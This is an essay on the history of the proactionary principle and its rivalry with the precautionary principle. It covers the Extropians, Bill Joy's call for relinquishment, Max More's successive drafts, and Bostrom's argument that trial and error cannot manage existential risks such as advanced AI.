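# The proactionary principle and the case for restraining advanced AI

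## The precautionary principle and the Extropians before 2004

The proactionary principle is a rule for judging new technologies. Under it, people are presumed free to innovate, anyone who wants to restrict them bears the burden of proof, and the losses a restriction causes count as fully as its benefits. The philosopher Max More drafted it with colleagues in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require protective measures against a possible harm before scientists have established it. More and his colleagues were transhumanists, who held that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death.

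The principle bears on artificial intelligence partly because two of the best-known advocates of restraint on AI, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, took part in the same transhumanist discussions as More in the 1990s. The AI exception is the position that governments should restrain advanced AI but leave technology in general free. This exception may be principled, or it may only restate the precautionary principle.

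In the AI debate, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. An existential risk, the subject of a 2002 paper by Bostrom, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A disaster that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could fully recover.

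### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle dates from June 1992, when governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This takes one excuse away from a government that would rather wait. It does not do much more than that. A government can still reject a measure as too expensive, and nobody in particular bears the burden of proof, meaning the duty to make the case. (Whoever bears that burden loses when the evidence is inconclusive.)

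The strong form, the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), came out of a much smaller meeting, held from 23 to 25 January 1998 at a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) lists 32 participants, including scientists, lawyers and environmental activists. They agreed that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They added that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the activity, not the public. The statement omits Rio's conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective.

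More's circle later misquoted the Wingspread statement. The July 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle* dates it to 1999 and drops the word "fully", which makes the participants sound readier to act without evidence than they were. It also distinguishes weak from strong precaution differently, by whether the threat has to be serious or irreversible. Both tests classify Rio as weak and Wingspread as strong, but actual policies can mix the two. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) combines the Wingspread burden of proof with Rio's sentence about serious or irreversible damage, but omits the word "cost-effective".

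Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide that would save a tenth of a region's wheat from insects. Two laboratory studies suggest that it could permanently wipe out the local wild bees, and two others find no effect. Under the Rio rule, the regulator cannot ignore the first two studies just because the science is unsettled. It has to consider cost-effective protective measures, and it might allow sales but forbid spraying while plants are in flower. It could also ban the product, though Principle 15 does not make a ban the default. Under the Wingspread rule, the company has to show that the pesticide is harmless to bees. It can't do that while the studies are split, so the pesticide stays off the market.

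If the only suspected harm were a mild rash that fades from farm workers' hands within a week, Principle 15 would not apply. The Wingspread rule would, because it covers any threat to human health. But it also requires an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". A regulator who took that requirement seriously would have to ask what farmers would spray without the new product.

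### Allowing harm and blocking benefit

A regulator can make the mistake of allowing a pesticide that turns out to be harmful, or of blocking one that would have done more good than harm. The people who met at Wingspread thought existing policy leaned towards the first mistake. SEHN reported their objection that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that victims must then prove what hurt them, which is hard.

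More's circle worried about wrongly blocking new products. *The Proactionary Principle* argues that a rule meant to protect health can damage it, because restrictions hamper economic activity and people in poorer countries are less healthy. It accuses campaigners against pesticide residues of overlooking the chance that restricting pesticides would raise cancer rates, but doesn't estimate that chance. Neither side counted how often each mistake happens, so the two complaints are best read as claims about which mistake institutions tend to overlook. Both have some merit. People harmed by a product can at least point to it, whereas people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market seldom know that they lost anything. On the other hand, a regulator can reverse a mistaken ban but can't reverse the extinction of a bee species.

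Simple arithmetic shows when the burden of proof matters. Suppose the pesticide brings 1 unit of benefit if it is safe and does 9 units of net harm if it isn't, and let *p* be the probability that it isn't. Allowing it does more good than harm on average when (1 − *p*) × 1 is greater than *p* × 9, or when *p* is below 10%. A regulator who knows that *p* is 2%, or 40%, can decide without any special principle. But if the evidence shows only that *p* is somewhere between 2% and 40%, the decision for or against the company depends on who bears the burden of proof.

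The threshold also falls as the possible harm grows. With 999 units of harm instead of 9, it drops to 0.1%, and few companies could show that a new product is that safe. If the possible harm is human extinction, the threshold may be too low for any evidence to meet, so a rule that works tolerably for pesticides might not work for superintelligence.

### The Extropians and their mailing list

More and his associates founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and it grew into the Extropy Institute, a non-profit with More as its president. They used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More listed five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. *The Extropian Principles* (1998) listed seven, and replaced "spontaneous order", which the earlier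 version had tied closely to the free market, with "open society".

How libertarian the movement was is disputed, and its members argued about it at the time. In a November 1997 exchange, More (1997) maintained that the principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea, and Bostrom asked whether they did not at least imply that something broadly like it was good. Bostrom seems to have had the stronger case, since the 1996 text looked forward to an evolution away from democracy, among other systems, towards power shared among autonomous agents and coordinated by markets.

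The same text contains an early version of the complaint against precaution. More wrote that Extropians "vigorously resist" people who use the state to impose their own judgments of safety. But the passage is about self-experimentation, such as taking an untested drug to sharpen one's memory, where the person who takes the risk also suffers the harm. Liberty is much easier to defend in that case than in the case of a pesticide that drifts onto a neighbour's land, or an AI system that could harm people who never agreed to its construction. The 1996 and 1998 versions both favour "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies and oppose stifling progress, but neither specifies what to do when those two commitments conflict.

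Much of the arguing took place on the Institute's mailing list. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants and the economist Robin Hanson among the movement's alumni. Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, told CryptoCoinsNews that the discussions "were often pretty extensive". For its first years the list was open only to paying members and nobody archived it, leaving a large gap in the record. When Yudkowsky (1999) found this out, he compared the loss to the burning of a great library.

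The surviving record shows that members disagreed about AI from early on. In September 1998 they debated the Singularity, a point beyond which change becomes too rapid for anyone today to foresee what follows. Hanson reported that he and More had challenged the novelist Vernor Vinge's claim about its timing. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) took up a separate question, whether humans could predict anything about minds far above their own. He thought they could, in outline, much as ants predict some of what humans do.

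### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

The public challenge came from inside the computer industry. In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. Their products can copy themselves, so one mistake multiplies, and they need no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who estimated the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, who gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

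Joy rejected settling space because it would abandon most people to their fate and might carry the danger along. He also rejected defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, because they seemed to him at least as dangerous as the things they would guard against. He concluded that the remaining option was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. This goes further than strong precaution. Under the Wingspread rule, a company may proceed once it has shown that its product is safe, whereas relinquishment would rule out some of the research that could show this.

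Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, later formalized in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. He acknowledged the weakness of the comparison. The new technologies have enormous commercial value and are hard to separate into civilian and military uses, so inspections would have to be on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

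On the Extropians' mailing list, one member dismissed the essay as standard Luddite stuff before More had read it. Clements (2000), who had read it, expected "a watershed event". More's full answer, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on 7 May. It argued that relinquishment could not work and that it would be wrong even to try.

The first charge rests on enforcement. More argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though those are comparatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because only the responsible would disarm. He preferred to speed up research in open societies and work on defences, though he would accept narrower limits that developers adopt voluntarily,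 such as designing nanomachines to stop working without some scarce ingredient. The nuclear example is weaker than he made it sound, because fewer than ten states had ever built such weapons by 2000, and a defender of restraint might be content with that record for a dangerous technology.

On ethics, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and could bring an infinite reward. He thought Joy's bet was good only if relinquishment also required little sacrifice, and he argued that it did not, because people die every day of diseases that the relinquished technologies might cure. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time. The phrase is effective, but it obscures the difference between individual deaths and extinction. When individuals die one by one, others are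 born and the species continues, whereas extinction would also prevent any future births. How much this matters depends on whether people who do not yet exist count morally, a question More did not address.

He did acknowledge that part of his disagreement with Joy was about values and could not be settled by evidence. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, "that would not make it the most ethical choice" for anyone who values the free search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits. Few people who now argue for faster AI development would say this so bluntly.

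More thought genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he granted that transhumanists "must continue to address" the prospect of an "unfriendly AI" that rapidly improves itself. He proposed that humans absorb the new machine intelligence into their own bodies and institutions quickly enough to avoid a contest between the two. He also called for "preventative measures against rogue AIs" but did not specify them. So in 2000 More and Joy agreed that the danger was real, but disagreed about whether anyone could stop the technology and what would be lost by stopping it.

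### The bioethics council of 2003

The other provocation was a report on biotechnology, not AI. The President's Council on Bioethics, which President George W. Bush had created in November 2001 under the physician Leon Kass, delivered it on 15 October 2003. *Beyond Therapy* examines the use of biotechnology by people who are not ill but want better children, superior performance, ageless bodies or happy souls. Its chapter on ageless bodies challenged the Extropians' central hope. The chapter's conclusion suggests that people may need an awareness of limited time to be serious, to love and to search for meaning. It adds that if everyone kept the body of a thirty-year-old, the old would have little reason to make way for the young, and a choice that looks attractive for each person could turn out badly if everyone made it.

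The Extropy Institute oversimplified when it called the report "ultraconservative". The Council described its purpose as educational, declined to propose laws, and insisted that it was not condemning biotechnology. Its members also did not all agree. According to a letter by Sinsheimer (2004), the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn later lost her seat, apparently because she had objected to some of the text in *Beyond Therapy*.

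*Beyond Therapy* did not apply the precautionary principle either. The principle concerns harms that nobody has yet established, whereas the President's Council on Bioethics held that the bigger ethical questions would remain even if the techniques were perfectly safe. On 14 February 2004, the day before it opened an online summit, the Extropy Institute promised a "ProActionary Statement" to counter both the report and the precautionary principle in *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004). More had only recently added the word "proaction" to *Principles of Extropy* (2003), as another name for the practical optimism of the earlier versions. A rule about the burden of proof could answer the Wingspread statement directly, but it was a less obvious reply to Kass, whose doubts concerned what would happen if the technology worked.

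## What the proactionary principle says, 2004 to 2013

### The Vital Progress Summit and the versions of the text

The Vital Progress Summit took place online from 15 to 29 February 2004. In its list of *Conferences & Summits*, the Extropy Institute described it as a discussion and debate about *Beyond Therapy*. Natasha Vita-More, by then the Institute's president, chaired it, and the ten keynote speakers included More, Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. More then wrote the principle, drawing on the keynote statements and the participants' discussions. By May the website Fight Aging! had published a summary of *The Proactionary Principle*, presenting it as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies and longer lives.

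More kept revising the text for nine years. Version 1.0 of *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft for public comment, has seven parts, and its opening paragraph addresses only people who want to restrict a technology. It requires them to bear the burden of proof, rely on science rather than popular perception, and count the benefits that a restriction would forgo. In version 1.2, dated July 2005, More widened the opening to also cover people who develop and deploy technologies. He also added duties to consider alternatives, hear the affected parties, keep the method simple and review the decision later. More describes this version as having nine parts, but it lists ten.

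In November 2005 More posted what he called an almost-final draft to the Extropians' mailing list, and mentioned he was halfway through a book about the principle. This draft of *The Proactionary Principle* also has ten parts. More had merged the preference for dealing with proven threats into a longer list of priorities and, in its place, added a new part on respecting the different trade-offs people make.

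The last ten-part version is *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, which More posted on his blog. He added that restrictions should apply "as narrowly as possible consistent with being effective". The 2005 versions required a review only once enough time had passed for conditions to change, so officials could have complied with a review held after the damage had happened. Under the 2008 wording, the review must also come soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action". An early review helps both people exposed to a harmful product and innovators held back by a mistaken ban.

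More's chapter for *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), an anthology he edited with Vita-More, turned the ten parts into five "Pro-Actions" and moved the burden of proof to a preamble. More kept the rule about narrow restrictions and added that producers or users who cause harm should be liable for it and make restitution swiftly. He replaced the deadline for review with advice that organizations keep track of their forecasts and products, especially drugs and complex software.

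More added that greater uncertainty gives "less justification" for major policy changes. Supporters of precaution see uncertainty as a reason to act early, whereas he now saw it as a reason to leave policy alone. This reasoning favours innovators only where no regulation exists yet. In a country that already licenses new drugs, it would be an argument against abolishing the licences.

### The ten parts of the 2008 text

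The 2008 version works best as a decision procedure. In shortened form, its parts are:

1. Guard the freedom to innovate. Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
2. Use the best objective methods, such as explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate.
3. Be comprehensive. Consider all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose by giving up the technology and what they would use instead.
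4. Take input from everyone whom the decision could affect.
5. Keep the method as simple as the other parts allow.
6. Set priorities. Put threats to human health before purely environmental ones, immediate threats before remote ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and lasting damage before passing damage.
7. Keep measures proportionate. Consider restrictions only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe, and discount it if people could adapt to it.
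8. Respect people's different values, and let them make their own informed trade-offs where feasible.
9. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and count the benefits of technology in full.
10. Revisit the decision, late enough for conditions to have changed but early enough to correct a mistake.

Suppose that a new heart drug would save 10,000 lives a year. It resembles an older drug that damaged the liver, so it may also kill 500 patients a year, and a regulator is thinking of holding it back for three years while researchers run a larger trial. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

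The company may sell the drug unless the regulator makes the case for waiting. The regulator therefore asks experts with no stake in the outcome to estimate the danger, and appoints one of them to argue against the majority. The experts estimate a 30% probability that the fatal reaction is real. The regulator also hears from patients, doctors and the company.

Waiting three years would lead to 30,000 more deaths from heart disease. It would prevent 1,500 deaths if the liver reaction is real, or 450 on average, given the 30% probability. The regulator also has to consider what patients would take in the meantime. If an older treatment would save 4,000 of the 10,000 each year, waiting would lead to 18,000 more deaths, still far more than it could prevent. The priorities in part 6 also put heart disease first, because it is a proven and immediate threat while the liver reaction is hypothetical.

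A 30% chance of 500 deaths a year is probably enough to justify some restriction, but a three-year ban is not the narrowest one that would work. The regulator could instead let the company sell the drug on condition that it tracks the first 20,000 patients. If a million people take the drug, 500 deaths a year is one in 2,000. About ten of the tracked patients should therefore die of liver failure within a year if the suspicion is right, so the regulator would schedule its review for the end of that year. Meanwhile, doctors would warn patients of the risk, and someone with mild heart disease may decline a drug that someone with severe disease would accept.

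The burden of proof makes no difference here, because even if the reaction is real, the drug would save 9,500 more people a year than it killed. A larger trial could improve the warnings but could not justify a ban. A regulator who extended the Rio rule from the environment to medicine would reach the same conclusion, since a delay that allows 30,000 deaths to prevent at most 1,500 is not cost-effective. Only the Wingspread rule, read literally, would keep the drug off the market.

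Suppose the reaction would kill 50,000 patients a year instead of 500, and experts can only put its probability between 5% and 40%. Selling the drug for three years is better than waiting if the probability is below 20%, because 20% of 50,000 is 10,000. The evidence doesn't settle whether it is below 20%, so the company wins under More's rule and loses under the Wingspread rule.

However, if a year of tracking would reliably reveal the reaction, an early review would let the regulator withdraw the drug after one year instead of three. Selling would then save 30,000 lives over the three years if the drug is safe and lose 40,000 in the first year if it isn't. That makes selling better than waiting if the probability that the drug is unsafe is below about 43%, which includes the experts' whole range. So the review, which More added almost as an afterthought, can help the innovator more than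 the burden of proof does, provided that the harm shows up quickly and stops when sales stop. A review after one year wouldn't help if the liver damage took ten years to appear.

### Six criticisms of precaution

Versions 1.0 and 1.2 both contain six criticisms of the precautionary principle. More accused its supporters of assuming the worst case, neglecting established dangers, treating regulation as harmless, ignoring the benefits of technology in favour of nature, shifting the burden of proof onto innovators, and departing from the common law. He knew that the principle comes in weaker and stronger forms, but thought them all inadequate.

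More's complaint about the burden of proof applies to the Wingspread statement but not to the Rio declaration, which does not assign the burden to anyone. Much the same is true of his complaint about the common law, which holds people liable for injuries they cause, especially when the risk was foreseeable. He compared precaution to a preliminary injunction that nobody had to win in court. This fairly describes what would happen to the heart drug under the Wingspread rule, but under the Rio rule a government could decide that liability or a warning label was the most cost-effective measure.

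Whether the weak form treats regulation as harmless depends on what "cost-effective" means. The Lancaster University economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, interprets the term as requiring a full cost-benefit analysis, including any new dangers that a regulation creates. His example is the international phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and they could cost many times as much as CFCs, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. A government that weighed these effects before acting would comply with Principle 15 and also satisfy More. The complaint has more force against the Wingspread statement, which doesn't require measures to be cost-effective.

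The remaining complaints are mostly about how campaigners behave. More acknowledged this in a 2005 lecture, when he said that precaution "does not explicitly" favour nature over humanity but does so in practice. His evidence was cases such as Alar, a chemical used to regulate apple growth, which went off the market in 1989 after what he considered a misinformed public outcry. One such case shows that people can misuse the principle, but it doesn't show how often they do.

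By 2013 More was making the more ambitious argument that the precautionary principle, taken literally, would have blocked aeroplanes, aspirin and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. He asked how the principle could guide decisions if people don't take it literally. *Precautions & nature*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues more precisely that because regulation always creates risks, a rule against all risk forbids the regulation it requires. But the essay makes this criticism only of the "strongest forms" of the principle.

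More's question has a good answer, because regulators can combine precaution with other rules. In *Knowing and acting*, the philosophers Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe how the European Commission did this in 2000. The Commission treated the decision to invoke precaution as political, but required the resulting measures to be proportionate, consistent and non-discriminatory, and to take account of costs, benefits and new scientific findings. Much of More's 2008 list was therefore already official policy in Europe as part of the precautionary principle, which he was attacking.

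Nicholson defends precaution more directly in *Renewing the Precautionary Principle for the Development of Complex System Technologies*, arguing that the charge of neglecting lost opportunities fails for some complex technologies because developing them brings greater uncertainty and worse potential harms than going without them would. If that is true of a technology, counting the lost opportunities will not justify developing it. The dispute with More is then about which technologies this applies to.

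### The nanotechnology lecture

More tried to apply the principle to one technology, nanotechnology, in a lecture in Lincoln, Vermont, on 20 July 2005, published as *Proactionary Nano-Policy* (2006). He accepted that nanotechnology might bring dangerous particles, targeted weapons and machines that multiply like a cancer, as well as better health, longer lives and a restored environment. His concern was who would weigh the risks against the benefits.

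More thought that regulators lean towards caution because the public notices only one of their possible mistakes. An official who approves a deadly drug may make the front page and lose the job, but nobody in Congress investigates why a useful drug never reached the market. As an example, More mistakenly said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The FDA had kept it off the American market in the early 1960s, and most of the affected children were born abroad, so the case shows what a cautious regulator can prevent. His point about incentives doesn't depend on this example and is still plausible.

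Max More proposed structuring decisions so that officials' biases do less damage. He recommended publishing forecasts and the methods behind them, and especially appointing a devil's advocate, which he said companies and government agencies almost never do. He also wanted regulators to look beyond a restriction's immediate effects and ask what people would do instead.

In the lecture, More argued that regulation is least useful against military and terrorist uses, which people may fear most, because nobody would submit a terrorist device to the FDA for approval. He also feared that a global regulator would impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone. As alternatives, he suggested industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards on companies, and pressure from socially responsible investment funds.

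More was right that product approval does not catch terrorists. But governments can also control the sale of dangerous materials and specialized equipment, which affects people who would never apply for a licence. More's alternatives would work even less well against a terrorist, who has no reason to follow an industry standard or worry about investors. His argument therefore weakens the case for one form of regulation but gives little support to voluntary measures. It also does not address accidents, which could come from law-abiding companies that submit their products for approval.

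### Neutral rule or presumption

In the same lecture, More described the principle as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". This seems wrong, because a rule that lets the innovator go ahead whenever the evidence is inconclusive favours innovation, just as the Wingspread rule favours caution. More could reply that he meant only that both sides' arguments are fully considered. By 2013 he was less keen to sound neutral, and warned readers not to confuse balance with being "middle-of-the-road".

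Apart from that presumption, much of the principle is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including most of More's instructions about comparing alternatives and counting lost benefits. Econlib (2007), an economics website, praised him for appreciating opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose one option over another. His instructions to hear affected parties and respect their values go beyond cost-benefit analysis but don't conflict with it.

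Parts 6 and 7 do conflict with cost-benefit analysis, which already gives an unlikely harm less weight by multiplying it by its probability. More's preference for proven over hypothetical threats discounts the harm a second time. One of Econlib's readers noticed the problem and suggested adding "ceteris paribus", which would make the priorities harmless tie-breakers that apply only when other things are equal. Without that change, a regulator might deal with a small proven threat before a much larger one that is merely probable.

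Part 7 is a bigger departure, because it rules out restrictions unless the harm has "both significant probability and severity". A technology with a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100 million people would cause 100,000 deaths on average, so a cost-benefit analyst would take the risk very seriously. Under More's rule, someone could argue that a one in 1,000 chance is not significant and that no restriction deserves consideration.

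The extreme case is human extinction, which Yudkowsky raised in his reply to the November 2005 draft. More addressed extinction in the 2013 chapter, where he named superintelligent AI, runaway nanomachines and engineered viruses as possible causes. He thought that people should discuss such risks without obsessing over them, and that stopping progress would itself be risky. But he did not change the requirement of significant probability, and he did not return to AI at length until 2023.

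Max More assigned the burden of proof without specifying the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be. Kaivanto makes this distinction when discussing precaution. He cites an environmental campaigner who wanted to forbid risky activities until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur", a stricter standard than criminal courts use.

The missing standard matters for the version of the heart drug that might kill 50,000 people a year. If opponents have to show that the drug probably kills more people than it saves, they need a probability above 50% and will lose. If they only have to show that it does more harm than good on average, a probability of 20% is enough when there is no early review, and they may win. Both readings fit More's words, so a libertarian and a fairly cautious health official could endorse the same principle and disagree about most of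 the hard cases.

### Regulators' incentives and forecasts

Hal Finney, the programmer who had joined the 1998 debate about the Singularity, replied to the November 2005 draft within four hours. He thought the principle was good policy but doubted that regulators could carry it out.

One of Finney's worries was forecasting, because the draft asks officials to imagine what a technology might do and judge how likely each outcome is. Members of the mailing list had recently discussed a paper which found that people are bad at this kind of scenario-building and usually underestimate risk. The obvious alternative is to look at how similar technologies turned out, but he noted that members had not agreed on whether past technologies are a useful guide to entirely new ones. In the 2013 chapter, More recommended "reference-class forecasting", which relies on past cases of the same kind. This helps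 with a new heart drug, since there have been many heart drugs, but much less with a technology that has no close predecessor.

Finney also worried that regulators would make unbalanced decisions even under a balanced policy. A business executive who takes a successful risk gets some reward, whereas a regulator gets little or none and is still blamed for failures, so regulators will exaggerate risks whatever principle the government adopts. As a toy example, Finney suggested that regulators could share in the profits from technologies they allow and pay for the harm they cause. He thought incentives like these might achieve most of what More wanted without any change of principle. If he was right, the burden of proof is partly a crude correction for regulators' poor incentives.

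The toy example would work well enough for the heart drug, where gains and losses arrive steadily and a regulator could pay for both, but it would work badly for rare disasters. Nobody can pay for a million deaths, so a regulator with a share of the profits would be tempted to approve a technology that is very likely to be lucrative but has a small chance of catastrophe. Finney conceded that his scheme would not be perfectly neutral about risk. He preferred research into which forecasting methods work, including betting markets on scientific questions, an idea Hanson had promoted among the Extropians.

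### Reversible decisions

Jamais Cascio, a writer for the environmental website WorldChanging, was dissatisfied with both principles and proposed a third. The blog post *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006) quotes it at length. When a useful technology might have serious but uncertain drawbacks, he wrote, decisions should have "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision". For example, companies should design genetically modified crops so that farmers could remove them from the environment if problems emerged. He also wanted decision-makers to count the benefits of going ahead, as More did, and to consider how people might misuse the technology.

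Cascio's rule adds something that More's principle lacks, because it affects which option officials choose, whereas More's review determines when they look at a decision again. An early review made it much safer to sell the heart drug, but only because the regulator could stop the harm by withdrawing it. Cascio would have regulators check before the first sale that withdrawal would stop the harm. More did give irreversible damage some priority in part 6, but in 2013 he complained that supporters of precaution never explain irreversibility, and said that an irreversible change may be trivial.

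Reversibility doesn't always favour caution. A regulator can lift a ban on the heart drug after three years but cannot bring back the patients who died in the meantime. Cascio's rule needs a way to compare irreversible losses on both sides, but it doesn't contain one. A few thousand deaths and the loss of a species are both irreversible, but few people would treat them as equally bad.

Cascio doubted whether people could always reverse a technology or predict its outcomes, and he offered the principle as a rule of thumb. Some kinds of knowledge are a clear problem for the principle, because nobody can reliably withdraw information once others have copied it. The Kurzweil Library's *Dangerous Knowledge* (2006) introduced his proposal with the case of the 1918 influenza virus, whose full genome was already on the internet.

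The 2006 blog post also raises the political objections that companies may refuse to give up a profitable product, that a ban may create a black market, and that armed forces never give up a weapon. The last claim is too strong, since the United States had given up its biological weapons, as Joy pointed out in 2000. Still, reversibility helps only if someone is willing and able to reverse the technology.

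### How far the two principles conflict

In Holbrook and Briggle's summary, a technology is guilty until proven innocent under precaution and innocent until proven guilty under proaction. They argued, however, that the two principles are "not all that different" in policymaking. Both are meant for cases in which a new technology may bring harm as well as benefit and the science is uncertain, and both leave officials a great deal of discretion.

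Their main example was fracking, which means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. In 1947 engineers in Kansas pumped 1,000 gallons of thickened petrol into a gas well. The result was disappointing, but earlier trials gave them reason to continue, and by 2010 companies had used the technique about 2.5 million times. The engineers had some knowledge of how much gas they might get, but not of what the chemicals might do to groundwater. The companies made the profits but did not bear the full cost of any pollution.

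This example counts more strongly against More's allocation of the burden of proof than Holbrook and Briggle suggest. A company usually knows more about its chemicals than the people living near the well, and it has more money for research. If the neighbours bear the burden, the people with the least information have to produce the evidence, while the company has little reason to look for it. More's supporters could answer that liability gives the company a reason to look, since it will have to pay for the damage later. That answer works only if the neighbours can eventually prove what polluted their water, which was the difficulty the people at Wingspread had complained about.

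Briggle went further in a 2013 exchange about the paper with Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska. He thought it made sense to call someone "a proactionary", but he denied that there was a single proactionary principle that could turn that outlook into policy. The variety of versions supports him. On his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly used the same name for a rule that people should try a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists, because no technology is ever proven safe. Kelly's rule is bolder than More's at the start and stricter afterwards. More would probably not have minded, since he thought the ideas mattered more than the exact wording, but a regulator deciding about a drug needs exact wording. Holbrook and Briggle also noted that no official policy had cited the proactionary principle, so there was no record of regulators applying it.

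Kaivanto explains most precisely when the two outlooks are compatible. He compares precaution with the innovation principle, which a group of industrial companies has promoted in the European Union since 2013. The weak form of this principle requires officials to assess how a regulation would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that it is compatible with weak precaution because both involve weighing the consequences of each possible mistake, whether blocking something safe or allowing something harmful.

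He borrows a method that statisticians developed for picking out signals from noise. A regulator should block an innovation if the evidence is more than *L* times as likely to appear when the innovation is harmful as when it is harmless, where

*L* = (probability harmless ÷ probability harmful) × (net cost of wrongly blocking ÷ net cost of wrongly allowing).

Wrongly blocking the more dangerous heart drug for three years leads to 30,000 deaths, and wrongly allowing it leads to a net 120,000, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.25. If the initial probability of harm is 5%, then *L* is 19 × 0.25, or 4.75, and the regulator needs evidence that fits a harmful drug nearly five times as well as a harmless one before blocking it. If the initial probability is 40%, *L* falls to about 0.4, and the regulator needs fairly good evidence in the drug's favour before allowing it.

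Kaivanto says the regulator should show a red light at once when *L* is extremely low, because hardly any realistic evidence could justify approval, and a green light when it is extremely high. In between, the regulator should show an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. The amber range depends on how well science can distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones. If people think science can't do this at all, the range disappears, and even a small difference in their cost estimates puts them on opposite sides. Kaivanto suggests this is one reason the public splits into camps when it stops trusting scientists.

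The strong forms do not fit this scheme. Kaivanto thinks their supporters refuse to trade off some values, as if one kind of mistake were infinitely bad. More is not one of them, because he was willing to weigh costs and benefits. But he doesn't quite hold the weak innovation principle either, because Kaivanto defines both weak principles as leaving the burden of proof unassigned. A supporter of the Rio declaration could therefore accept nearly all of More's procedure. The exceptions are part 1 and the extra discounts in parts 6 and 7, which make it proactionary.

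Even the compatible forms have a practical limit, because a regulator can calculate *L* only by knowing roughly how large a loss each mistake would cause. Kaivanto thinks officials can learn this for a particular use of AI through a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test that use on a small scale for a limited time. He doubts this would work for general-purpose AI models, because people can use them in an open-ended range of ways and nobody can list all the possible losses. More's procedure has the same difficulty, since part 3 requires an estimate of a technology's indirect effects as well as its immediate ones.

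## The objection from extinction risk, 2002 to 2008

### Bostrom on trial and error

An early review made it safe to sell the heart drug because doctors could learn from the first few deaths and prevent the rest. But some disasters would leave nobody to learn from them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people therefore cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, where they see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. People learned to handle plagues, earthquakes and industrial accidents this way, but only because each of those disasters left most of humanity alive. He thought this long experience had also shaped people's intuitions and institutions, which might therefore be poor guides to a disaster that nobody survives.

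Bostrom called for "a proactive approach", meaning foresight and a willingness to take preventive action even at a high moral and economic cost. Within two years, More was using almost the same word for nearly the opposite policy. In version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle*, being proactive includes "learning by acting", and people deal with bad side effects through compensation and repair instead of prohibition. Kevin Kelly, on The Technium, went further, writing that people have to discover a technology's risks "by trial and error in real life". None of this works if a side effect kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, repair the damage or receive compensation.

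More could answer that people can usually try a small or weak version first. Bostrom accepted this for some risks, such as meteor impacts, where small ones help scientists estimate how likely a huge one is. But he noted that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Testing a weak version helps only if it fails in the same way as the strong one, and engineers would learn little about a self-copying nanomachine by testing one that can't copy itself.

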